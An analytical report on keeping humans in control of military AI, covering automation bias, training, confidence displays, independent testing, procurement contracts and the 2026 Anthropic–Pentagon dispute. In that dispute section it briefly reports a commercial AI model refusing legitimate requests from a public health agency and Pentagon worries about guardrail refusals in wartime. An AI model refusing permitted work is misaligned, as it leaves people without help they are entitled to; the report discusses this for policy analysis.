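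Limits on volume can keep an institution from spending every minute AI saves on another target. It can cap strikes at the number its reviewers have time to check. Four people who each spend ten minutes on a target, for example, can clear at most 576 targets a day. A commander with more targets than that must find more reviewers or choose the most valuable targets. Shereshevsky suggests legal limits, such as allowing AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets, or presuming a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He concedes that "high value" is hard to define and that a defender might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

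Any cap needs an exception for launchers that are about to fire, because a delay can kill more people than an error would. Exceptions tend to grow, so someone outside the targeting cell should count how often the cell uses them.

The last option is to make waiting less dangerous. A drone that can stay overhead lets a commander hold off without losing the target, and a missile that operators can redirect in flight gives them a few more minutes after launch. In the 30-minute timetable for nuclear warning, a country that can retaliate after an attack can let minute 24 pass and wait to see whether anything lands. This gives it far more time than any software could. Its leaders will wait only if they believe an order to retaliate would still get through after an attack. Money spent on communications that survive an attack may therefore do more than a faster algorithm to prevent a war over a false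 alarm.

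## Training people and designing the interface

A reviewer with ten protected minutes still needs a reason to doubt what the screen shows and the skill to check it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Armed forces are well placed to try both because, as Kahn points out, they have unusual control over their users' training and rules. But Konaev and colleagues found in 2021 that few US military research programmes directly studied trust between people and machines. Most of the evidence therefore comes from students and online volunteers doing civilian tasks, so a unit needs to repeat the tests on its own staff.

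### Letting people meet the system's failures

Seeing software fail changes behaviour much more than hearing that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a software aid that raised an alarm when something broke and named the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during practice, when it missed two of ten faults.

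In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with misses. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. After experiencing one miss, the warned students did nearly as well as the trained ones, so the main benefit of failure training is that people learn to catch the aid's misses before a mistake can kill anyone.

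This lesson did not carry over to wrong diagnoses, however. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between those who had seen misses and those who had not. Conversely, in an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but no more watchful when the aid was silent. A later experiment trained 45 people for three and a half hours and tested them a week afterwards. Those who had practised with an aid that missed faults were again very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test.

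An analyst who has practised only with launchers that the AI missed may therefore still accept a tractor that it has marked as a launcher. Training has to cover each kind of error that the unit wants people to catch, and probably has to be repeated. It also has to teach people to interpret what they find, because about one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

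These percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. The student experiment is consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 18 percent still missed the fault.

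Failure training can also make trainees distrust a system too much. The students saw the aid miss one fault in five. If a real system misses one in a hundred, trainees who take the practice session as typical will overestimate its miss rate twentyfold. Romeo and Conti (2025) note in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, that a system's first failure can be particularly damaging to trust. Instructors should tell trainees the measured error rates and end the course with a session in which errors are as rare as in real work.

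### Feedback on people's own accuracy

Feedback after each case shows people how often the system is wrong and whether they do any better themselves. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers on people working with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined those papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only ten included feedback on the right answers.

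They compared each human–AI team with the better of the person and the AI alone. They measured the difference using Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations; about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. When people had explanations but no feedback, the teams did worse than the better member alone (g = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the teams tended to do better (g = 0.3), although the plausible range, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. But the result makes sense, because people who are shown the correct answers can discover that a convincing explanation is sometimes wrong.

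People may learn very little from experience with an AI system if they never find out whether it was right. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 outputs from software that looks for skin cancer. The researchers did not tell participants the correct diagnoses, and the participants' trust did not become better calibrated as they went along. An analyst who spends months marking images without learning what they actually showed is in much the same position.

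*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes cases in which accurate feedback leaves people's stated beliefs unchanged, changes them too little, or changes them without affecting what people do. Suppose an operator expects 95 of 100 marks to be right, then sees a record showing that 80 were. If she still says 95, she may not believe the record or understand it. If she now says 80 but accepts marks as before, more statistics will not help, and the unit should look at her workload or the approval screen.

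Personal feedback also depends on luck. An operator who sees 30 results from a system that is right 90 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of seeing at most one error. She should see the whole unit's results next to her own.

### What general AI education changes

General courses teach how AI works and fails, but don't include practice on a particular system. The West Point and nine-country aircraft experiments suggest that educated or experienced people are less likely to follow wrong advice, although neither experiment randomly assigned people to a course. Neither gives good evidence that they also accept more correct advice, and the West Point figures on rejected advice are too unreliable to show whether they do.

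The two errors may have different causes, which could explain why education would reduce only one of them. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers, argues that people follow wrong advice because they fail to detect the AI's mistake, but reject right advice because they trust their own training and colleagues more. A course on AI failures helps people detect mistakes, but it gives them no reason to doubt their own judgement and may even make them more confident in it.

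*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern among people with professional expertise. When software showed only its answer and that answer was right, tutors got 20.6 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 13.4 percent for people recruited online. Courses may add to the problem by dwelling on memorable AI mistakes. A student who has seen twenty of these, and no case in which AI corrected a person, has mostly learned when to reject AI's answers.

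People need evidence about their own accuracy if they are to accept more correct advice. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 old yes-or-no cases and gets 78 right, while the software gets 90 right. They disagree in 24 cases, and the software is right in 18 of them and the analyst in 6. She learns from this review, as she could not from a general course, that the software is right in three out of four of their disagreements.

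The study of health workers treats rejecting correct advice as the safer error, because the worker falls back on normal care. That reasoning does not apply to an analyst who dismisses a correct warning about a launcher that is ready to fire.

A short course can also make people overconfident. Kahn and colleagues warn in the CSET brief that a little familiarity with a technology can have this effect, and they recommend qualification standards for users. A qualifying test, like an exercise with planted errors, should include some correct advice that looks strange. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, also recommend teaching operators about their own habits. They cite research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to other cars. An analyst who knows about this tendency is more likely to notice when she has begun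 to check the AI's advice less.

### Why explanations can raise trust in wrong answers

People often don't examine the reasoning in an AI system's explanation, although doing so should help them reject wrong answers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. If every answer comes with an explanation, people who do this will accept more of the wrong answers as well as more of the right ones.

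Checking an explanation also takes knowledge that the user may lack. Suppose software labels an object in an image as a launcher "because of its long body and the tracks leading into the trees". A farm trailer fits that description too. An analyst who doesn't know which features distinguish a launcher from a trailer will probably find the explanation convincing, while one who does know could have judged the image without it.

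The problem is worse with language models, because their errors, and the reasons they give for them, are fluent and plausible. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises earlier findings that ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when its answer was wrong, and that people with access to AI checked facts much less when answering medical questions, and did worse. A staff officer reading a machine-written summary of an enemy's intentions faces the same difficulty and has fewer ways to check the facts.

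Explanations can still reduce under-reliance. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning made people less likely to get a question wrong when the AI was right, but highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. That might suit a unit whose records show that it rejects too much good advice, but it could harm a unit that already accepts nearly all of the AI's advice.

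A rise in people's accuracy does not prove that explanations help them spot errors. Suppose software answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75 percent of the time, and people follow 60 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. They are right 55 percent of the time. If explanations raise both shares to 80 percent, people's accuracy rises to 65 percent, even though they now follow more of the wrong answers.

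Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not improve decisions. They found that both highly technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI. They favour designs that lead people to verify the answer independently. For example, each claim in an intelligence summary could link to the sentence in the original report that supports it. The unit would have to record how often people open the links, because links can reassure people who never open them.

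### Showing the source data

More detailed source information removed the preference for human analysts in the Israeli targeting experiments, but the kind of detail also matters. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with written specifications. Some people saw only the AI's combined verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications.

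Seeing the two separate verdicts made people follow the AI more when the verdicts agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed, so agreement persuaded people even though it did not make the AI more likely to be right. Participants were therefore not wrong to ignore disagreement, and the experiment cannot show how people would respond to disagreement that did signal an error.

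A military screen with separate verdicts from satellite images and radar could have the same effect. If the models behind them share a flaw, two green ticks will increase confidence for no good reason. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and stating what a conflict means for reliability. The screen might show that in tests the system was right 94 percent of the time when image and radar agreed and 61 percent when they did not. It should also let the analyst open the image and see its date, because a verdict alone gives them nothing to inspect.

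### Confidence scores and warnings about unfamiliar conditions

Confidence scores let people focus on doubtful cases. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which the scores improved diagnoses. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that, across their experiments, neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. One possible reason is that a score helps only if it is accurate and the user has information that the system lacks.

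A bare "95 percent" also leaves out where the number came from, whereas "Of 100 marks like this one over towns, 74 were right" gives a measured result for a particular setting. Designers should not treat a language model's "highly likely" as a measured probability, because the model may produce the phrase as fluently as the rest of its text. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes work on systems for analysts that calculate and express this uncertainty separately.

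A system can be confident about an image unlike anything in its training data, so it also needs a warning for unfamiliar conditions. The skin-cancer software that Ventura and colleagues used had a second score for this, which compared how the model processed a new image with how it had processed the most similar training images. In one case the cancer score was 98 out of 100, but the familiarity score was only 11, a sign that the user should treat the 98 with caution.

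All participants saw this second score, so the study cannot show whether it helped. They received different introductions, but only one reliably affected how closely their ratings of each case matched the software's performance. It showed them that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the output. The particular cases people saw mattered far more than any introduction.

Simple rules can cover many known limits of target recognition. The software can warn the analyst when there is snow, when the sensor is an untested type, or when a target record is more than a year old. A good decoy will trigger none of these warnings, because the enemy designed it to look familiar.

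People also learn to ignore warnings. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, according to Kahn and colleagues. Tesla later recalled two million cars and made the alerts more prominent, and it also began suspending the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. A unit can likewise enforce attention by making reviewers open a recent image before they approve a target. If this rule stops a third of all cases, though, staff will look for a way around it, so the unit should apply it only in conditions where tests found many more errors.

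### Asking for a judgement before the AI's

Cognitive forcing means requiring people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Recent research supports it more strongly than it supports giving people explanations of the AI's answers. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, and it can improve results even when explanations are available. It works because people have to look at the evidence before the AI's answer can influence what they see.

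The drawback is extra effort, which people tend to dislike. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that when an AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A unit that chooses its interface by asking users which one they prefer may therefore pick the one that makes the AI's errors hardest to notice.

Analysts who must record their own judgement before seeing the AI's may defend it and reject better advice, as can happen in an audit. A lighter requirement is to let them see the AI's mark but ask "Why might this be wrong?" before they accept it. Even that is too much for routine cases, because staff who answer the question 200 times a day will soon type the same words each time. It makes more sense to require a first judgement for strikes near civilians and for a random sample of everything else.

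### Passing uncertainty up to a commander

A commander who never sees the interface depends on what other people write about the output. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, an Alan Turing Institute report, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in British intelligence. They spoke to 30 analysts and officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials faced a fictional threat to an election and received reports based on an invented AI system.

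The officials examined the AI's findings more sceptically than they would other intelligence and wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. They trusted it more to identify events than to work out their causes. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

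Hughes and colleagues recommend simplifying the description of uncertainty in stages. Analysts start with several technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data. They reduce these to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating helps them choose from British intelligence's standard terms for probability. Decision-makers get a plain report, with a technical annex on request and a short expert briefing before a grave decision.

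A single rating makes the report readable, but it can hide the risk that matters most. For example, a report might list ten proposed targets, eight in open desert, where the software is right 95 percent of the time, and two in a town, where it is right 65 percent of the time. The average of 89 percent may sound acceptable, but the two targets in the town account for 0.7 of the 1.1 expected errors. The commander needs a separate rating for those two.

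A report can give the essentials in a few sentences: "Software identified this vehicle as a launcher. In tests over towns, 74 of 100 such identifications were right. An analyst confirmed it on an image taken this morning. We have no second source." People are most likely to drop the last sentence as the report moves up the chain of command, so the format should require it.

The exercise recorded what officials wanted but did not test whether layered reports improved their decisions. One interviewee thought that describing a tool at length could make decision-makers give it too much weight. A headquarters could test this by giving two groups of commanders the same findings in different formats and counting how many in each group approve a target that the evidence does not support.

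### Whether people and AI do better together

Having a person check an AI's output does not guarantee better decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

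One research team used the same setup and equally accurate AI for three tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at recognising birds could probably tell when the AI was wrong, but people who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews overruled it in the wrong cases.

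Berger and colleagues think these averages understate what teams can do, because a typical experiment gave people about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. In the three studies for which they had detailed data, people learned over time to side with a more accurate AI, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has improved a great deal since then, so an untrained human check probably lowers accuracy on more tasks now.

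That still does not justify removing the check from a strike decision, because these measures do not give extra weight to the errors that kill people. Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes and 950 are right. A reviewer rejects 30 of the 50 wrong ones, but also 60 of the 950 right ones. Accuracy falls from 95 to 92 percent, while the number of wrong strikes falls from 50 to 20. If a wrong strike counts as 10 points of harm and a missed target as 1, the reviewer has cut the total harm from 500 points to 260.

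A human check is most justified when the reviewer has evidence the software doesn't have, or when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If neither is true, the unit may do better to give the person a different part of the job. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task this way. The average result was positive, but too uncertain to rely on.

### One unit's first three months with a new tool

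The figures in this hypothetical plan are invented. A unit of 24 analysts receives software that marks possible missile launchers in satellite images. In tests, 92% of its marks were correct over farmland and 74% over towns. The unit follows the advice of Christianson and colleagues to introduce AI in phases and to monitor the operators as well as the software.

| Month | Training | Display | Measurement |
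|---|---|---|---|
| 1: exercises only | False marks, missed launchers and old records, with answers after each case | Image and date first, then the mark and its test record for that setting | Accuracy without the tool, expected accuracy of the tool, response to planted errors |
| 2: real images, but no decisions based on the tool | Weekly review of the unit's disagreements with the tool | The same, plus warnings for snow, untested sensors and old records | First and final answers, misses in unmarked images, response to warnings |
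| 3: live use to request a second look by drone | Short sessions on the errors found in month 2 | First judgement required over towns and in one case in 20 elsewhere | The same, plus time per case and a repeat of the planted-error test |

In the first week, each analyst searches old images without the tool and estimates how many of the tool's next 100 marks will be right in each setting. In the second week, 12 analysts chosen at random take the failure training, while the other 12 only read the test results. In the third week, all 24 judge 50 marks, of which 10 are wrong, and search ten images in which the tool has missed a launcher. Each group therefore makes 120 decisions on wrong marks, which should be enough to reveal a large benefit, such as a fall from 50 to 30 percent in the share of wrong marks people accept, but not a small one. If the training helps, the other 12 take it in the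 fourth week.

During the second month, the existing process still determines what is reported, so the analysts can learn where the tool fails without anyone acting on its mistakes. The commander gets half a page of results each week, with farmland and towns shown separately, and spends an hour judging a few images with the tool.

Before the trial starts, the unit writes down the results it will accept at the end of the third month. It might require that analysts follow no more than 30 percent of wrong marks, reject no more than 10 percent of right ones, and find at least as many launchers as they did without the tool. If analysts follow too many wrong marks, they need more practice with false marks or better images to check the marks against. If they reject too many right ones, each analyst should see how often she was right when she disagreed with the tool. If they miss more launchers than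 before, some of them should search images without any marks.

An analyst who barely meets the first two limits would raise accuracy over towns from 74 to about 85 percent, but lower it over farmland from 92 to about 88. The unit could therefore keep the human check over towns and let the tool request drone flights over farmland on its own, since a false mark there wastes only a flight. Before any strike, an analyst would still have to examine what the drone found.

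## Organising independent testing, purchasing and reporting

The unit in that plan set its limits in advance and measured itself honestly, but the institution above it can still be wrong about the software. The people who buy the software, approve it and write the rules for its use seldom see the unit's results. They see a supplier's demonstration, a programme office's summary and the failures that somebody chose to report.

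### How an institution comes to believe something false

A ministry that buys the highest-scoring of several tools can overestimate its accuracy even if no supplier has lied. Suppose ten companies offer tools that are each right 80 percent of the time, and the ministry tries each tool on 50 cases. Through luck alone, the best of the ten will typically score about 88 percent, so the ministry will expect 88 percent accuracy from a tool that is right 80 percent of the time. Testing the winner again on new cases corrects the overestimate, but by then the ministry may have announced its choice.

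An agency may have no standard to test a product against. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that companies sometimes introduced AI to an agency that had set no specific requirements for it.

The programme office that manages a purchase also needs it to succeed, because its budget and its officers' careers may depend on it. Few officers will hide a disaster, but many will describe a mixed result generously, and these small adjustments add up. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and three levels of command each pass on every success but only half the failures they hear about. The top level will learn of 12 or 13 failures and conclude that the system is right almost 99 percent of the time, when the true figure is 90 percent. Secrecy has the same effect if the people who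 know about a failure are not allowed to tell the people who make the decisions.

Standing orders can make people rely on a system more than they trust it. An operator may know that only 80 of every 100 marks are correct, but have orders to treat each one as confirmed. Petrov's instructions in 1983 and the Patriot crews' training in 2003 both pushed people towards accepting the computer's output. If an operator is already well calibrated, somebody has to change the order, because more training in scepticism won't help.

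### Testers who do not answer to the buyer

Independent testers need to choose their own test cases, see the raw results and report to someone who can stop the purchase. They also need budgets and careers that don't depend on the programme they test. The US Congress set up an independent testing office in 1983, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It oversees operational tests, most of which the armed services carry out, and reports to Congress every year.

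In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work the law did not require and to cut its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the order reduced the office's civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The reorganisation also closed the directorate for emerging technologies but added units for cyber and space.

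GAO reviewed the results in June 2026. The remaining staff said they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Work on a support contract had also stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. According to Defense News, the review found a risk but did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops unnoticed.

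The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. (Breaking Defense describes 173 as the total before about 90 removals, but the fall from 265 to 173 already accounts for 92.) Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and others left because DOT&E decided it no longer needed to oversee them.

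Coverage is thinnest for weapons on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E's list included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, even though the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. DOT&E staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests required by law.

The other 95 or so efforts may still have had operational tests, because each service has its own test organisation. But those testers belong to the service that wants the weapon, and nobody outside it routinely checks their plans. The figures also cover weapons of every kind, so they don't show how many AI systems lack outside scrutiny. GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of the fast track. The Pentagon responded only with technical comments.

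### The case for speed

Hegseth defended the cut by arguing that DOT&E did redundant work that slowed the delivery of good weapons, and his memo projected savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he made the broader argument, quoted by Defense News: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should accept more bad purchases so that troops don't have to fight without good equipment.

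Whether a test justifies its delay depends partly on how long it takes and how reliably it finds flaws. A hypothetical defensive system would save four soldiers a month and has an 80 percent chance of being sound. Waiting six months for a test loses 0.8 × 24, or about 19 lives on average. If the system is flawed, it would shoot down friendly aircraft and kill 200 people before anyone fixed it. A test that always finds the flaw therefore saves 0.2 × 200, or 40 lives on average, which is well worth the delay. A test that finds it only half the time saves 20, which barely justifies waiting. A three-month test that always finds it loses about 10 lives to the delay and still saves 40.

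Slow or careless testing can therefore do as much harm as good, but these figures are also a reason to hire enough skilled testers to work quickly. GAO doubts that testing is the main cause of delay. In June 2025 it found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. It compares tests to a "canary in the coal mine" because they reveal faults that were already there, though programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing. It recommends involving testers from the start and testing repeatedly during development. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

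Twelve years is irrelevant for most AI software because the model will be obsolete much sooner. But the case for speed is much weaker for missile warning than for a chatbot that edits memos.

### Contracts that let the buyer test

Even well-staffed testers can do little if the contract doesn't give them access. The government needs the right to run its own test cases on the exact version it will use, to keep those cases from the supplier, and to share the results with every unit that has the software. It also needs access to the system's logs.

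Testers have more difficulty getting access to a model when an agency buys AI as a service, because the supplier runs the model and delivers only its output. An Air Force respondent to a survey for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Testers can measure a model's error rate without seeing inside it, but unless they know what data the company trained it on, they can't be sure that the data didn't include their test cases.

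The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, its instructions or its safety filters, and should let the government keep the old version until it has tested the new one. This matters even if overall accuracy stays the same. For example, both versions might get 200 of 2,000 test images wrong, but 60 of the new version's errors might be on images the old one got right. Experienced operators would then have learned to trust the system on nearly a third of the images it now gets wrong. The government may have to install an urgent security fix at once and test it afterwards.

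Buying rights to inspect and modify software costs money, and companies may refuse to sell them. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring such rights in military AI has become "conflicted". The Pentagon may also be slow to learn which terms work. GAO found in April 2026 that the Pentagon did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, including useful terms on testing and data rights. The Pentagon agreed to start collecting them.

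### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

A 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned both how the Pentagon could use Claude and what Claude could do reliably. Anthropic had won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and that autumn the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, Anthropic refused, and in early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

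Anthropic restricted the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons largely because of performance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that these weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but wrote that today's most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds.

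The Pentagon worried about a different kind of reliability, namely whether the supplier and its software would keep working in a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said he was alarmed by what might happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight and left people at risk (Fortune, 2026). He also realised that the Pentagon depended on Claude and had no alternative. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he says he needs "a reliable, steady partner".

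Michael also argued that autonomy is sometimes the safer choice. He said that if a Chinese hypersonic missile left 90 seconds to respond, a human operator might be unable to pick out the target, while an automatic response in space would carry little risk. This fits the earlier rule that the threshold for acting can be low when false alarms do little harm. The argument still depends on the software being able to tell a missile from a satellite, which only a test can show.

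Testers can measure both kinds of reliability by counting wrong targets and by counting refusals of legitimate requests as misses. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, before Anthropic and its partners addressed the problem. But neither side seems to have supported its public statements with an error rate for autonomous engagements, so outsiders can't judge which was better calibrated.

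According to Michael, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile scenario and for drone swarms, but he objected that he could not predict every use for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. Approving uses one by one is a sensible way to match trust to performance, but a military can reasonably object to needing a supplier's permission for each one in a crisis. The Pentagon could instead obtain broad rights in the contract and let its own independent testers decide when the software is ready for each use. This would protect people only if the testers had enough staff and the power to withhold approval. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman quoted by Security Management, said that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

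Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that Anthropic had no access to it once deployed. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". In October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to grant one.

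Neither ruling settles whether Claude is accurate enough for any military task. The majority's point about new versions applies to every AI supplier. Notice of changes, followed by a new test, would address much of it.

The dispute may also make some suppliers less willing to admit their products' weaknesses. Such admissions are useful evidence for buyers, because sellers usually have reason to claim the opposite. The dissenting judge warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label, and suppliers could take that as a reason to keep quiet. The Pentagon argued, and the majority accepted, that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. On that view, a supplier can still describe its product's limits as long as it does not forbid uses beyond them.

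### Permission in stages

Under staged permission, what a system may do depends on how it has performed in tests. For example, the unit in the three-month plan might wait until its tool had met the error limits for requesting drone flights before letting it propose targets for an analyst to confirm. Each stage needs its own error limit, which should be stricter when the possible harm is greater. Michael told the podcast covered by SecurityWeek that the Pentagon was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on risk. Those procedures could work this way if the levels depend on measured results.

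Institutions find it easier to grant permission than to withdraw it, so the rule for moving a system down a stage should be in writing from the start. For example, auditors might check 200 marks each month from a tool whose permitted error rate is 5 percent, and move it down a stage if 17 or more are wrong. If the tool's true error rate is still 5 percent, it has about a 2 percent chance of failing the check through bad luck. If the rate has risen to 10 percent, the chance of failing is nearly 80 percent.

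With 12 checks a year, a sound tool has about a 25 percent chance of failing at least one. A failure should therefore lead to a temporary restriction and a larger sample, rather than a final judgement. Otherwise commanders will treat the checks as a nuisance and ask for exemptions.

### Reporting failures without blame

Monthly samples miss rare failures, which the institution will learn about only if the people who see them report them. One model is civil aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots, controllers and others since 1976. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

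A military version would need the same separation. An inquiry into deaths may have to assign responsibility, and no reporting scheme should protect someone who knowingly broke the law. But most reports would concern smaller matters, such as a wrong label that an analyst caught. These should go to an office outside both the reporter's chain of command and the programme office.

Leaders can misread counts of reported failures. Suppose one unit reports 40 failures in a year and another reports 10 from the same amount of work. Suppose also that, in exercises, the first unit reported 80 percent of the planted errors and the second reported 10 percent. If they report real failures at the same rates, the first unit had about 50 and the second about 100. A commander who praises the second unit for its low count will encourage both units to report less.

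Reports also have to reach the supplier in some form. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't directly observe how the Pentagon uses Claude and can't see the risk scores that the government version records. This protects military secrets, but it means the company can learn about a failure on a classified network only if the government reports it. An office with the right clearances could remove the operational details and tell the company what type of error occurred.

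### Who oversees AI at the Pentagon

The Pentagon calls its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". A 2021 memo set out six principles for it, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. According to GAO's October 2026 report, a single office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, is in charge of both developing AI across the department and overseeing its responsible use.

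Officials described the Responsible AI Division's job as speeding up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. That works well when the system is good, but rigorous assessment of a poor system should reduce trust and slow adoption. An office judged by how fast AI spreads has little reason to publicise such a result.

The division is also very small. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that only three of its ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI at the time, or 126 per filled post, although individual services and agencies have their own staff for this work. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished. According to Bot Mutiny, a council meant to coordinate the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials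 from four parts of the department said it could have helped with problems they had during that period.

The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that six respondents had identified operational risks, and four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles. The department needs to monitor a system's outputs after deployment to know when to withdraw permission to use it. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring, and three did not know whether there would be any.

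The survey shows that monitoring was not yet routine enough for every project's officials to know about it. But ten projects can't represent 378, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The survey also took place in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for an "AI-first" force.

The Pentagon agreed with both of the auditors' recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. NPR found that it had done neither by 22 October, but the audit had been published only eight days earlier. It matters more that officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. In a January speech, Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

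### What national and international rules require

Most official rules on military AI ask for testing. They differ in whom they bind and how much they leave to the tester.

| Rule | Force | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
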